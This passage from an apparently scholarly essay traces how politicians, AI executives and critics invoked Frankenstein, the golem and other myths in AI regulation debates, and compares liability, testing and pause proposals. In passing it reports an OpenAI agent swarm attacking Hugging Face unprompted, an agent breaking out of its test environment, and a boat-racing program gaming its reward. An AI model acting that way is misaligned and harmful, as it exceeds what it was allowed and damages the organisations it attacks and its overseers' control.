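In Gallego's version the doctor raises the alarm, which is odd because Shelley's Victor tells nobody for most of the novel, even when a court condemns Justine, a servant, for the murder his creature committed. He goes to a magistrate in Geneva only after Elizabeth's death, and the magistrate hears him out but doubts that anyone could catch such a creature. Whether or not Gallego had that scene in mind, he put Congress in the magistrate's position and urged it to do more than the magistrate did.

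| Question | Johnson, 2019 | Gallego, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the creator? | Prometheus, standing for inventors in general | AI researchers and their companies |
| What is the fault? | None | Unclear |
| Who is harmed? | The inventor | Humanity |
| What remedy does the speaker want? | Global principles and safeguards by design | Action by Congress, starting with a special committee |
| Does he endorse the story? | No | Yes |

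The fault is the hardest of these to code because Gallego did not accuse the researchers of playing God or of abandoning what they had made. If anything, he gave his Dr. Frankenstein some credit for admitting responsibility.

Senator Ruben Gallego's immediate proposal was procedural. His office's press release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, described a committee with members and leaders from both parties, the power to subpoena witnesses, and a duty to recommend legislation. The release doesn't mention a monster. It quotes Gallego on the benefits of AI, including an estimate that the technology could add nearly $7 trillion to global output over ten years. He also argues that Congress need not settle every expert dispute about timelines or probabilities before it responds. Such a committee would postpone the choice between developer responsibility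 and a pause.

By late November he had chosen some of each. According to Focal News' *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026), an unsigned article on a local news site in Phoenix, he wanted:

- a ban on AI that teaches itself;
- safety tests on new models before companies release them;
- an agreement with China and Russia modelled on arms control, with tight limits on the sale of advanced American chips to China as a first step.

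The ban is a narrow pause on capabilities, and the tests follow the developer-responsibility model. Gallego presented the package as a middle way between people who want no limits on AI and people who want to stop it altogether.

The ban on self-teaching AI probably came from Coxon's warning rather than from *Frankenstein*. Gallego's press release cites Coxon on an industry-wide rush to build AI systems that can improve themselves, and the ban directly addresses that concern. The novel does contain a creator who fears that his creatures will multiply, but someone who had never heard of it could have proposed the same ban after reading about Coxon.

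The comparisons that Focal News quoted in November were also more practical. Gallego said that regulators already check cars and aircraft for safety and could do the same with AI models, and he pointed to the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. He cited the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents for a treaty. Comparisons like these are more useful than *Frankenstein* to somebody drafting a bill, because a car inspection involves an inspector and a test that the manufacturer has to pass before sale.

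### The same alarm without the monster

Gallego also made his argument without the story. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) quoted him calling AI "a true existential threat" in another television appearance. He said it was the first time people had created a technology that could destroy humanity and that something other than humans could control. This is the same point as in his comparison with the internet and nuclear weapons.

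Colvin's article, which the Associated Press published on 18 September 2026, quotes many politicians on AI, but none of the quotations mentions Frankenstein, Prometheus, a golem or a sorcerer's apprentice. Opponents in Michigan's Senate race made two of the strongest demands. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat, said "We need to all hit pause". He wanted to halt research on the most advanced models, create a new regulatory agency, and ban the use of AI to fire weapons or make hiring decisions. Mike Rogers, the Republican, wanted to slow development so that the government could catch up and introduce stricter protections.

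In these quotations, the senator who invoked Frankenstein's monster asked for a committee, while El-Sayed, the candidate who called for a halt, didn't mention it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if such stories pushed politicians towards a pause. A few quotations in one article can't settle the matter, and El-Sayed may well have mentioned Frankenstein elsewhere, but they do show that a politician can call for a pause without using the story.

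Speakers used the image of sleepwalking at least twice that week. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said at a rally that an ancient establishment, "barely capable of email", was sleepwalking into a technological revolution. He wanted inspectors in the leading laboratories and an international treaty. On CNN, Kasie Hunt asked Senator Chris Coons of Delaware whether the country had sleepwalked into a crisis. According to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026), Coons answered that it was running towards one. In both images, the fault lies with the country's leaders rather than with whoever built the machine, which helps a candidate who is trying to replace those leaders.

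On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency", as Novak (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse*. He cited experts' warnings that the human race could be in danger without safeguards, and asked Congress for immediate and bold action.

Politicians sometimes borrowed from fiction that wasn't frightening. *Lawmakers gathered quietly*, a news article about a meeting of members of Congress on AI, reports that Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, opened the meeting by marvelling at a company that had used AI to automate its factories. He said it was the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Many others at the meeting were worried by Anthropic's announcement that it was limiting its Mythos model to selected customers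 because the model could apparently break into the systems of banks and government agencies.

These events make it difficult to credit the stories with much influence. If Congress passes strict rules in 2027, a historian would have to separate the effect of Gallego's monster from the effects of the hacks, the resignation at Anthropic and the companies' own requests for oversight, all of which members of Congress could read about in the news.

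### The doctor's motives

When the people who build AI are the ones warning about it, opponents can attack them. The main sceptics did this in September 2026 and said little about myths.

President Donald Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" but accepted that AI needed some regulation, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Within days he called the warnings a "HOAX" and said he was "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs", Colvin reported. On 22 September, Datoc's *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Trump had ruled out "globalist" control and promised that the United States would keep racing to lead the world in AI. By then, some Republicans were calling the warnings a money grab.

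Critics on the left suspected financial motives too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, wrote that Coxon's statement had set off mass panic, the worst possible setting for making policy. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, not for safety. They were especially suspicious of a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to let the biggest firms coordinate their pace, which they saw as a step towards a cartel. They wanted to use existing laws instead. Enforcing antitrust law against AI companies would interfere with their business more than a new Senate committee would, so this position should not be coded as indifference to what the companies do.

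*Have we lost control over AI?* (Garzón, 2026) applied the same suspicion to the Frankenstein story itself. Alberto Garzón, Spain's minister for consumer affairs until 2023, published the essay in his own newsletter two days after Gallego's message appeared. He called Frankenstein's monster "a convenient story, one that distracts us from the doctor". He observed that leaders of AI companies had been predicting doom for years and that their companies' share prices had risen spectacularly. He wondered what kind of system it is in which the people who warn about a technology also have the greatest financial reason to keep developing it.

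A coder could easily misclassify Garzón's essay as dismissive because he mocks the monster, but he does not think AI is safe. The dangers he lists include job losses, the power of a few private companies, and the electricity, water and materials that data centres consume. He also worried that a country which lets an American firm manage its electricity grid has handed that firm a weapon. He and Gallego both focus on the maker rather than the creature. Gallego trusts the maker enough to quote him, while Garzón thinks the talk of monsters lets the maker escape blame.

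At a Senate hearing on 12 September 2023, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so it had an interest in senators believing him. Some senators had evidently tired of grand claims by March 2026, when one hearing was titled "Less Hype, More Help".

Others in Washington worried about AI built by a rival. On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, with the subtitle "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". On that view, the danger is that the rival will finish first. *Frankenstein* is then a poor guide, because Victor had no competitor and could have stopped whenever he liked. Gallego's proposed agreement with China and Russia is an attempt to deal with this problem.

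### Lawsuits instead of monsters

Senators who argued for holding developers liable usually cited social media as a warning. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two other witnesses. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, said in his opening remarks that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and had failed to act when it had the chance. As a result, he said, children had been exposed to predators and toxic content.

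Blumenthal's comparison answers the five questions better than *Frankenstein* does. The creators are companies that everyone in the room could name, and the victims are children, some of whose parents are voters. The companies are partly at fault, and so is Congress, which let them release their products without rules. The old stories rarely include a legislature, so they offer no example of one at fault. The comparison also suggests a remedy. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, had been a well-known obstacle to suing social-media companies. A senator who regretted that protection could promise not to repeat it for AI.

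Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, began by asking whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. When Altman suggested an agency to license the most powerful models, Hawley replied that companies tend to capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked why Congress should not let people sue instead. He had raised the atom bomb without proposing arms control, and his comparison, like Johnson's to Prometheus, was a poor guide to his policy.

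Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, did borrow from an old tale at that hearing when he said that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. Like the apprentice's broom, the genie is a power that somebody releases and cannot recall, but Booker meant that AI would go ahead whatever Congress did, so the useful question was how to regulate it. Used this way, the image is an argument against a pause. Gallego's wording is similarly weak support for a ban, since a rule against making monsters comes too late for one that is already loose.

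At the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July 2023, Amodei told the senators that AI might within a few years help many more people carry out biological attacks. The old stories don't cover this danger well, because the machine does what its user asks and the user intends the harm. None of the four plots involves someone stealing the creation to misuse it, so a legislator who relied on them might forget to require security against this.

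The most concrete case for liability came on 16 September 2025, when Hawley chaired a hearing on harm from AI chatbots. The witnesses included Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots. Both families were suing the companies behind the chatbots, and Hawley wanted such companies to face juries. A jury can handle a case like this because it involves a particular product, a record of what the chatbot wrote, a company that sold it and a family asking for damages. The family still has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which may be difficult, but courts know how to judge such claims.

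Liability can deter a company from causing harm that it would survive to be sued for, but it protects much less well against extinction, which would leave no plaintiffs, no court and no company to pay. This may be why politicians who talk about extinction tend to ask for tests, treaties or a halt, while those who talk about injured children ask for lawsuits. The size of the feared harm would explain this difference whether or not the speaker had mentioned Frankenstein.

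The analogy with social media has its own limits. It mainly shows what happened without strict rules, so it can't show which rules would have worked. It may also make the case against AI developers look weaker than it is. A social network mostly carries what other people write, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies, so the company behind it can less easily claim to have only passed along someone else's words.

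In written testimony to a House committee on 10 December for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Branch (2025) opposed giving AI developers broad immunity from lawsuits. He argued that earlier technologies, "from railroads to pharmaceuticals to social media", show that a lack of early guardrails multiplies harm and destabilises markets without speeding up progress. He also objected to efforts in Congress to override state AI laws. His history is selective, as histories in testimony usually are, but unlike the legend of the golem of Prague, it can be checked against evidence, such as what happened to drug safety after governments began to require tests.

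In severity, the hacks of 2026 fall between the chatbot cases and the end of the world. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment behaves rather like the monster in the films, but the organisations it attacks survive and can find out whose agent it was. On 29 September, after Trump met the heads of several AI companies at a lunch, a reporter asked him who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking (Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026). Hawley's answer from 2023, to let the injured party sue, would cover that case.

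## How opinion writers and AI companies used the stories

Senators who mention Frankenstein usually do so in one sentence, but opinion writers and company executives can take several pages, so it is easier to see what they think the old stories teach. Some tell the stories as warnings against making a dangerous thing at all, some as lessons about looking after it once it is made, and some as evidence that fear of technology is an old bad habit. AI executives who warn about their own products rarely name a myth, though their listeners often connect the warnings to one.

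### Harari's two fables

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari opened his 2024 book *Nexus* with two stories, from which he draws the moral "never summon powers you cannot control." In the Greek myth of Phaethon, a boy learns that the sun god is his father and demands to drive the chariot of the sun. The god warns him that he won't be able to control the horses, but Phaethon insists. He loses control and scorches the earth until Zeus kills him with a thunderbolt. The other story is Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, which a reviewer in Philosophy Now considers a guiding metaphor of the book.

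Taken literally, those six words describe the capability-pause model. The story of Phaethon fits that model better than the sorcerer's apprentice does, because a licence or a training course won't help if nobody can control a power. The apprentice could have learned the word that stops the broom, but in Ovid the sun god says that not even Jupiter could drive the chariot.

Harari endorses the warning in both fables but then finds fault with them. He says their only advice is to wait for a god or a sorcerer to put things right, and humanity has nobody like that. He also thinks hubris is the wrong explanation, because Phaethon and the apprentice are individuals who overreach, whereas real power comes from large numbers of people working together. In a passage quoted in another review, getAbstract's *Uncontrollable Power*, Harari writes that the way people build these networks predisposes them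 to use the power unwisely.

Harari's proposals follow from the explanation he prefers. He wants governments to ban bots that pretend to be human, much as they ban counterfeit money, and to hold companies responsible for what their algorithms do. Above all, he wants institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but most of the book's programme is regulation, which is much less drastic than the moral alone would suggest.

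### Raising the creature

Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* reached Netflix in November 2025. That month Dov Greenbaum, a law professor at Reichman University in Israel, and Mark Gerstein, a professor of biomedical informatics at Yale, used it to argue for regulating AI. Their Los Angeles Times article also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate*. They write that Shelley's lesson is "don't walk away from what you create", and that popular culture misreads it as "don't create dangerous things". In their reading, Victor's sin was refusing to raise his creature and treating the consequences as someone else's problem.

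Latour had read the novel in much the same way in 2012, but Greenbaum and Gerstein attach a far more detailed policy to it. Their model is drug regulation. A drug company can't predict every effect of a new compound, so it runs trials, and most compounds fail before they reach patients. The two professors want AI developers to:

- document where their training data comes from and keep out faulty machine-written text;
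- test systems meant for law, medicine or finance before release, and record their error rates;
- watch for failures after release and report them to a regulator, which could order warnings, restrictions or withdrawal.

They worry that under the EU's AI Act, a small start-up might spend more on lawyers and paperwork than on its product. They would therefore scale the duties to the harm a system has caused. An assistant that made few errors would get only some extra monitoring, while one with persistent problems would be taken off the market until its maker fixed it.

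Greenbaum and Gerstein's argument is an almost pure example of the developer-responsibility model, and they name the story they draw it from. But their opening example fits the model badly. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after AI made up 21 of the 23 case citations in a brief. The lawyer, who was the AI's user, had neglected a duty to check the citations. To hold the developer responsible, Greenbaum and Gerstein need their further claim that such fabrications are inevitable, because companies train these systems to sound plausible and to guess when they don't know.

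They also write that "the fork in the road comes after creation, not before", but their rules about training data would apply before there was any creature to abandon. The drug analogy is also incomplete here. A compound that fails a trial stays in the laboratory, whereas the OpenAI model that attacked other organisations in 2026 was still being tested by the company, so rules that start at release would not have covered the attack.

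Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, used the golem for a similar purpose in a 2017 article, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*. Like the European Parliament that year, he wanted Asimov-style laws to bind people rather than robots, in his case the people who use robots and algorithms. In his reading, the golem legend is mainly about the conduct of the people who make and use the golem. Worrying about the golem's character instead is what he called the homunculus fallacy, which is to imagine a little person inside the program with its own good or bad intentions.

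Balkin's own three laws begin with a duty of good faith that the operator of an algorithm owes to its customers, like a doctor's duty to a patient. Operators also have duties to everyone else, mainly not to shift the harms of their systems onto them. He compared such harm to pollution. Suppose a firm sells scores that employers use to reject job applicants. The applicants are not its customers, but a careless score could keep thousands of them out of work. Under Balkin's approach, the firm would be responsible for that harm even if it intended none, as a factory is responsible for its smoke.

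These duties fall on whoever runs the system, which may be a bank or employer that had no part in building it. So the golem story serves as an argument for duties on users as well as makers, as it did for Wiener.

### Fear as superstition

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words in which he likened the reaction to AI to a "moral panic" (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

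Andreessen (2023) traced the fear that AI will kill everyone to Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and then the Terminator films. He allowed that such myths may be useful because they make people think about real risks, such as fire burning down a city. But he thought they leave out the much larger benefits and stir up emotion where people should be reasoning. He argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it is a category error to suppose it might decide to kill anybody, because evolution never shaped it to fight for survival. He loosely summarized the novel as the story of a technology of eternal life that rises up to destroy humanity, whereas Shelley's creature takes revenge on a few people close to Victor.

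A program can do harm without a will to live or a grudge against its makers. In a well-known example from 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then both at OpenAI, described a program that the company had trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the program scored by steering the boat through the same barrel in endless circles, bouncing off walls and setting the boat on fire. Like the magic in Wiener's tales, it delivered what its makers had asked for rather than what they wanted. Clark (2025) retold the story in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* and argued that nobody had yet solved the underlying problem.

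Andreessen's essay names the myths to dismiss fears about AI, and it also proposes a policy. He wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could, with no restrictions on open-source models and no government protection for the leading companies. He argued that existing laws already forbid most of the bad things a person might do with AI, and that the police should enforce them. Under this policy, the user would usually be held responsible for harm.

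He returned to the subject that October in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where, according to Hagy (2023), he added the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to the modern versions of the Prometheus myth. He also reversed the old plot by placing the guilt on whoever stops the maker. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder.

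Policy analysts had been making a more careful version of the case for a decade. In a 2013 law-review article, Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, analysed what he called "technopanics", meaning intense public and political reactions to a new technology that go well beyond the evidence of harm. He attributed them to nostalgia, the news value of bad news and interest groups that gain from alarm, among other things. He proposed letting people experiment by default and dealing with harms as they appear, partly through the courts. This approach includes lawsuits against manufacturers, which Senator Hawley, who was far more anxious, later favoured too.

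The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, took up the same argument. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. Its analysts also described a cycle in which alarm about a technology climbs, peaks and fades as people get used to it. In 2023 its Center for Data Innovation applied the cycle to chatbots and image generators and urged regulators to be cautious. Instead of Frankenstein, the think tank used the story of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In the award organisers' version, the people who resist the machine are at fault.

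The technopanic argument relies on a record of past fears that proved unfounded, and that record depends on who picks the examples. Early fear of the telephone is now mostly forgotten, but people feared asbestos and leaded petrol far too little. In other cases, fear led governments to pass safety rules, which then made the original fear look silly. The record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would be left to write it down. The argument is a good reason to ask for evidence of a particular danger, but it can't show in advance that none will be found.

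### The creature in the dark room

Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, first gave his October 2025 essay as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. He began by recalling that as a child he would mistake shapes in his bedroom at night for creatures, until he turned on the light and saw a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "true creatures". He added that "like all the best fairytales, the creature is of our own creation".

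*Frankenstein* and the golem legend have that plot, but very few fairy tales do. Later in the essay Clark stares at the pile of clothes in the dark and is "sure it is coming to life", which is close to Victor's position on the night he succeeds. But Clark names no myth, so a careful coder would record a resemblance rather than an invocation. Unusually, he warns mainly against denial, though he also says it would be "extraordinarily arrogant" to think this work would be easy. He says people who insist that the creature is a pile of clothes are sure to lose, while those who admit that it is real may find a way to tame it and live with it.

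Balkin would presumably call this the homunculus fallacy. Clark anticipated this objection and said his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are aware of anything. He is frightened because their makers can't fully explain or predict them. He describes AI as something companies grow more than build, and he saw early signs of systems helping to design their successors.

The policy Clark asked for was nonetheless mild. He wanted companies like his to listen to the public, including labour groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to make demands of the companies. People anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data". People worried about children's mental health should force the companies to monitor for harm and share what they found, and people who feared misaligned AI should force them to publish details. These are disclosure duties, at the lighter end of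 the developer-responsibility model. Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, remarked that Clark had reached no firm conclusion about how imminent the danger was.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to Clark's essay the day after it was published by accusing Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups.

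### The executives in September 2026

Less than a year later, the heads of the leading companies asked for much more than data sharing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the first to do so. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted the passage on 6 September. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

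On 12 September Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

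Under his plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed and would also let evaluators in. Twelve years after his remark about summoning the demon, Musk wrote "Dario is right."

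Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked countries to agree that nobody should let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman wanted fast and accurate reporting of incidents. The White House's science adviser replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global bodies to govern it.

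Altman went further than Amodei on one point. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that companies shouldn't train a model unless they have an extremely strong case that people can control it. He considered the risk of catastrophe unacceptable whether it was put at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. This amounts to a conditional pause, since a company that couldn't make the case would have to stop. He also said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Stanciuc (2026) put that promise in the headline *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

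Amodei has rejected a halt. Pacing "does not mean halting model training", he wrote in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. The first three are ordinary developer responsibilities. The last two draw on the capability-pause model, but they limit how fast a company may advance and don't obviously limit how capable its models may become.

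Neither man mentions Frankenstein, a golem or a sorcerer's apprentice in his reported remarks or in these essays. Journalists presented the session as that kind of story. In the headline of ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the executives beg the world to "please control the AI technology we created". Pearl (2026), in a mocking article for the technology site Gizmodo, called the session an "AI spooky story show".

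That year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The story has no overreaching maker, and its lesson is that legislators should hurry. An executive has good reason to prefer it to *Frankenstein*, since a company selling a product would hardly want customers to think of a maker whose creation is a disaster from the first night.

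### Does fear sell?

Critics make two charges against executives who say they fear AI. The simpler is that voicing this fear is advertising, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. Andreessen made this point in 2023 by quoting a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann about Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

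There is some circumstantial evidence that AI companies' warnings also serve as marketing. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from a slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". The language of the warnings can also be flattering. In his January essay, Amodei wrote 12 times, by Quartz's count, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is a threat but also something many businesses would like to rent. The Quartz writer thought the essay also read as "a positioning statement".

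The timing of these warnings is weak evidence that they are marketing, however, because the same people have been giving them for a decade. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic had a product or a share price. These early warnings make it hard to believe that a marketing department invented the fear, but it may still have been useful from the start, since worry about AI helped both companies attract researchers and donors or investors.

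People with less to gain have issued similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had spent nearly three years at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after six weeks and accused both companies of recklessness. A departing researcher calling his employer reckless would be an unusual form of publicity, though Stauffer (2026) raised the possibility of a stunt in her title, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*

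To test the charge properly, someone would have to compare a company's sales and valuation after a warning with those after an ordinary product launch. Garzón cited rising share prices, but during a boom these can't distinguish the effect of a warning from that of a launch.

The charge of regulatory capture is more serious because it can be true even of a sincere executive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which would be asking the government to make its rivals carry out the tests and audits the company already does. He also observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

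Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. The law requires those supervisors, and a bank that defies them can face enormous fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people who earn far more and would sooner or later apply for one of their jobs. He thinks the evaluators would be less like bank supervisors than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron. His objection is somewhat weaker if the law requires evaluators and someone other than the AI company hires and pays them. In September Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other leading companies, and in November he included them in his proposed legislation.

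Coordination between companies drew more suspicion. Competitors who agree to slow production are ordinarily breaking the law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. Wimbish and Dayen pointed to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a standards body to regulate themselves. Such critics could also quote Amodei, who wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that fear losing the race, but agreeing to slow down is weak evidence of good faith if no company risks its position by doing so.

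The executives' defenders can point to some sacrifices. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", although Wimbish and Dayen suspected a financial motive. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. When Sacks accused the company of hurting start-ups, Amodei replied that the California transparency law it had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

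Lobbying is better evidence than speeches, and it doesn't fit either account neatly. Time magazine revealed that in 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI lobbied the EU to lighten the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose systems like its own. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. A company that wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors should have welcomed both laws, as should one that believed its own warnings. OpenAI behaved more like an ordinary business that prefers light rules. Anthropic asked for changes to the California bill, got several, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

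The kind of slowdown a company supports would also be some evidence of its motives. A fixed ceiling on capability hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can keep working until they catch up, while a speed limit that applies to everyone tends to preserve the companies' current order. Amodei, whose company was ahead in September by Karpf's account, has asked mainly for speed limits. He has a respectable reason, since he thinks AI's benefits are too great to give up, and he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But a legislator who wanted to know how much the leading companies would give up could ask them to support a ceiling.

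## Studies that code policy documents and news coverage

Measuring how common mentions of Frankenstein are requires choosing texts by a rule unrelated to monsters, reading all of them and recording what they contain. Researchers have done this with national AI strategies and news stories. Some used content analysis, in which coders sort passages into set categories and compare the totals. More used discourse analysis, the systematic study of how texts construct a problem, its actors and its solutions.

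Very few of these researchers were looking for the story of a maker who loses control of a creation. Their work is still useful because it shows which other stories governments told when they began to write AI policy. Some of those stories lead to quite different conclusions about who should do what.

### Governments' own documents

For *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues collected 49 documents on AI policy from the European Union and the United States. Governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups published them between 2016 and 2018. The team included only standalone documents about AI in general, leaving out replies to public consultations and documents limited to particular areas such as hospitals or schools. Six people coded the passages about the roles of the state and society and met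 regularly to compare results, but their account of the method gives no figure for how often they agreed.

The team followed the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön in treating a frame as a story about what needs fixing and how to fix it. In the story the coders pieced together, a few very large companies control the development of AI and pay too little attention to what society needs. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, complained in 2017 that the "big five" technology companies controlled nearly all AI development. The remedy in this story is a more active state and more public involvement. The state is supposed to both promote AI and protect people from it. Ulnicane and colleagues point out that the documents are vague about how to stop powerful interests from capturing the process.

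This story blames the maker, but nobody in it loses control of a creation. If anything, the companies have too much control. The story leads towards the developer-responsibility model through an old worry about monopolies, which a legislator could hold without knowing the golem legend.

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared, institutionally backed visions of the future that a technology should bring or prevent. They closely read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, grouped the themes they found, and worked out how the themes fitted together.

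All four governments tell much the same story. They say that AI is inevitable and will change everything, and that a country needs it to stay rich and safe because others are already competing for it. They also say that the results could be wonderful or terrible, so the nation needs strong leadership now. German officials put the competitive part most bluntly when they wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the call for leadership doesn't follow from the claim that AI is inevitable, because leaders can't do much to steer something that nobody can resist.

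The governments differed mainly in what they hoped to get from AI. Germany wanted ethical AI for its manufacturers, France wanted AI in the service of humanity, the United States under President Trump wanted free enterprise and national greatness, and China wanted a more orderly society. The governments then funded these visions, and Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the spending helps bring about the predicted future.

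*Frankenstein* might support a pause in AI development or rules that hold developers responsible for what they make. Victor chooses to make his creature, so readers can blame him for making it or for running away. A story in which AI is inevitable weakens the case for both policies, because it leaves no particular maker to hold responsible and no point in asking anyone to pause.

Bareis and Katzenbach use the word "myth" in a special sense. Following the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, they treat a myth as a story that is neither true nor false but "living or dead", and their main example is the belief that general AI is always about to arrive. They also report a reference to one of the old stories, in a speech President Emmanuel Macron gave at the Collège de France in March 2018. Macron drew on Descartes and Prometheus to present a humanist vision of AI. He also warned that technology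 might become a means of control instead of freedom, but by their account he used Prometheus to describe AI's promise rather than to make this warning.

### Fear of falling behind

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, looked for feelings in a larger set of strategies. "Normative entrainment" is their term for how a reader's feelings and judgments may come to match those expressed in a text. They coded 22 documents from 21 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The documents date from September 2017 to February 2020 and total 1,068 pages. One of the researchers also took part in three committees drafting strategies over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts.

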